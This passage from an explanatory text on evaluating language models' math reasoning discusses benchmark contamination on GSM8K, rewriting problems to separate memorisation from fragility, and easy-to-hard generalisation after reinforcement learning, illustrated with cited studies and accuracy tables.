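Correcting a score from an estimate of contamination alone is therefore risky. *DCR* (2025) gives Qwen2.5-7B a contamination score of 36.1% on GSM8K and reduces its accuracy by that fraction, from 59.5% to 38.0%. This 21.5-point correction is much larger than any drop Zhang and colleagues measured with new problems. They tested other models, so the results don't contradict each other, but measuring accuracy on new problems is more convincing than adjusting a score by estimated contamination.

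The measured gap also depends on how the problems are rewritten. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changes the content of a problem but keeps the final answer, which saves the work of finding new answers. However, a model that recognises the problem could still give the memorised answer and be marked right. Changing the numbers exposes such a model, especially if it gives the old answer to the new problem, but may also make the arithmetic harder. *ConStat* (2024) separately estimates how much a model depends on a benchmark's wording and on its particular questions.

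One can check whether one version of a benchmark is harder by giving both versions to people, or to models trained before the benchmark existed. Another check is to separate the kinds of error. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) counted logical and arithmetic errors separately on GSM8K problems with altered numbers. Arithmetic errors became more common as the numbers grew. With the mildest alterations, logical errors rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and about 1 point for GPT-4o, and fell by 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Harder arithmetic doesn't explain the rise for Gemma, but either memorisation or fragility could.

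Those two can be separated by altering both old problems and problems written after the model's training ended. Suppose a model has these accuracies:

| | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old public problems | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| New private problems | 84% | 80% | 4 points |

The model can't have memorised the new problems, so the 4 points must come from fragility or from the altered problems being harder. The other 6 points suggest memorisation, provided that the alterations make both sets harder by the same amount. If people or a model with a calculator do equally well on the original and altered versions of the new problems, fragility is the most likely explanation for the 4 points.

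### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Another way to create a shift is to split problems by difficulty. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) did this with computer-generated problems, which models are less likely to have seen in pretraining. In one type, people give objects to each other or compare how many they have, and each step of the solution depends on the one before. The training problems needed one to five steps and the OOD problems six to 18.

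The study's main question was whether it helps to train on problems in order of difficulty, and it found no consistent benefit. But it also reports accuracy at each difficulty level, before and after ordinary training by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model mainly for correct final answers:

| Model | 1 step | 5 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 11–18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, before | 95% | 39% | 16% | 5% | 3% |
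| Llama 3.2 1B, after | 98% | 90% | 87% | 60% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 100% | 75% | 70% | 62% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after | 100% | 98% | 98% | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, before | 100% | 98% | 94% | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, after | 100% | 98% | 95% | 88% | 75% |

The models were more accurate on in-distribution data than on out-of-distribution data in every setting, and Mordig and colleagues take this as a sign that the models struggle to learn the underlying rules.

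Formally, this is a covariate shift, since the rules for solving the problems stay the same. But it differs from a shift from photographs to drawings, because we should expect lower accuracy on harder problems even without a shift. All three models did worse on longer problems before this training, when neither range was in distribution in the study's sense.

A longer problem also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others, its accuracy on ten steps should be the square of its accuracy on five. This predicts 96% for the trained Llama 3B, close to the actual 94%, but 81% for the trained Llama 1B, which actually scored 60%. So compounding errors could explain about half of the 3B model's small drop and less than a third of the 1B model's.

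Even the rest can't be confidently attributed to the training range, because Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy falls further than the simple rule predicts both before and after training. A better control would be a second copy of the model trained on the same number of examples, drawn from all the difficulty levels. If that copy scored 85% on ten-step problems and the copy trained on easy problems scored 60%, the shift would account for 25 points, and the remaining 15 points of error would reflect the task's difficulty.

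Accuracy on the harder problems also depended on the training method. Reinforcement learning generally improved it if the model had some initial ability, but supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate worked solutions, sometimes left it lower than before training. These results come from artificial problems and models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they may not hold for larger models or more natural questions.

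Splits by length have a similar problem, because longer questions usually also need more steps. One can test length alone by adding irrelevant sentences to a short problem without changing its solution, and test the number of steps by varying it across problems of equal length.
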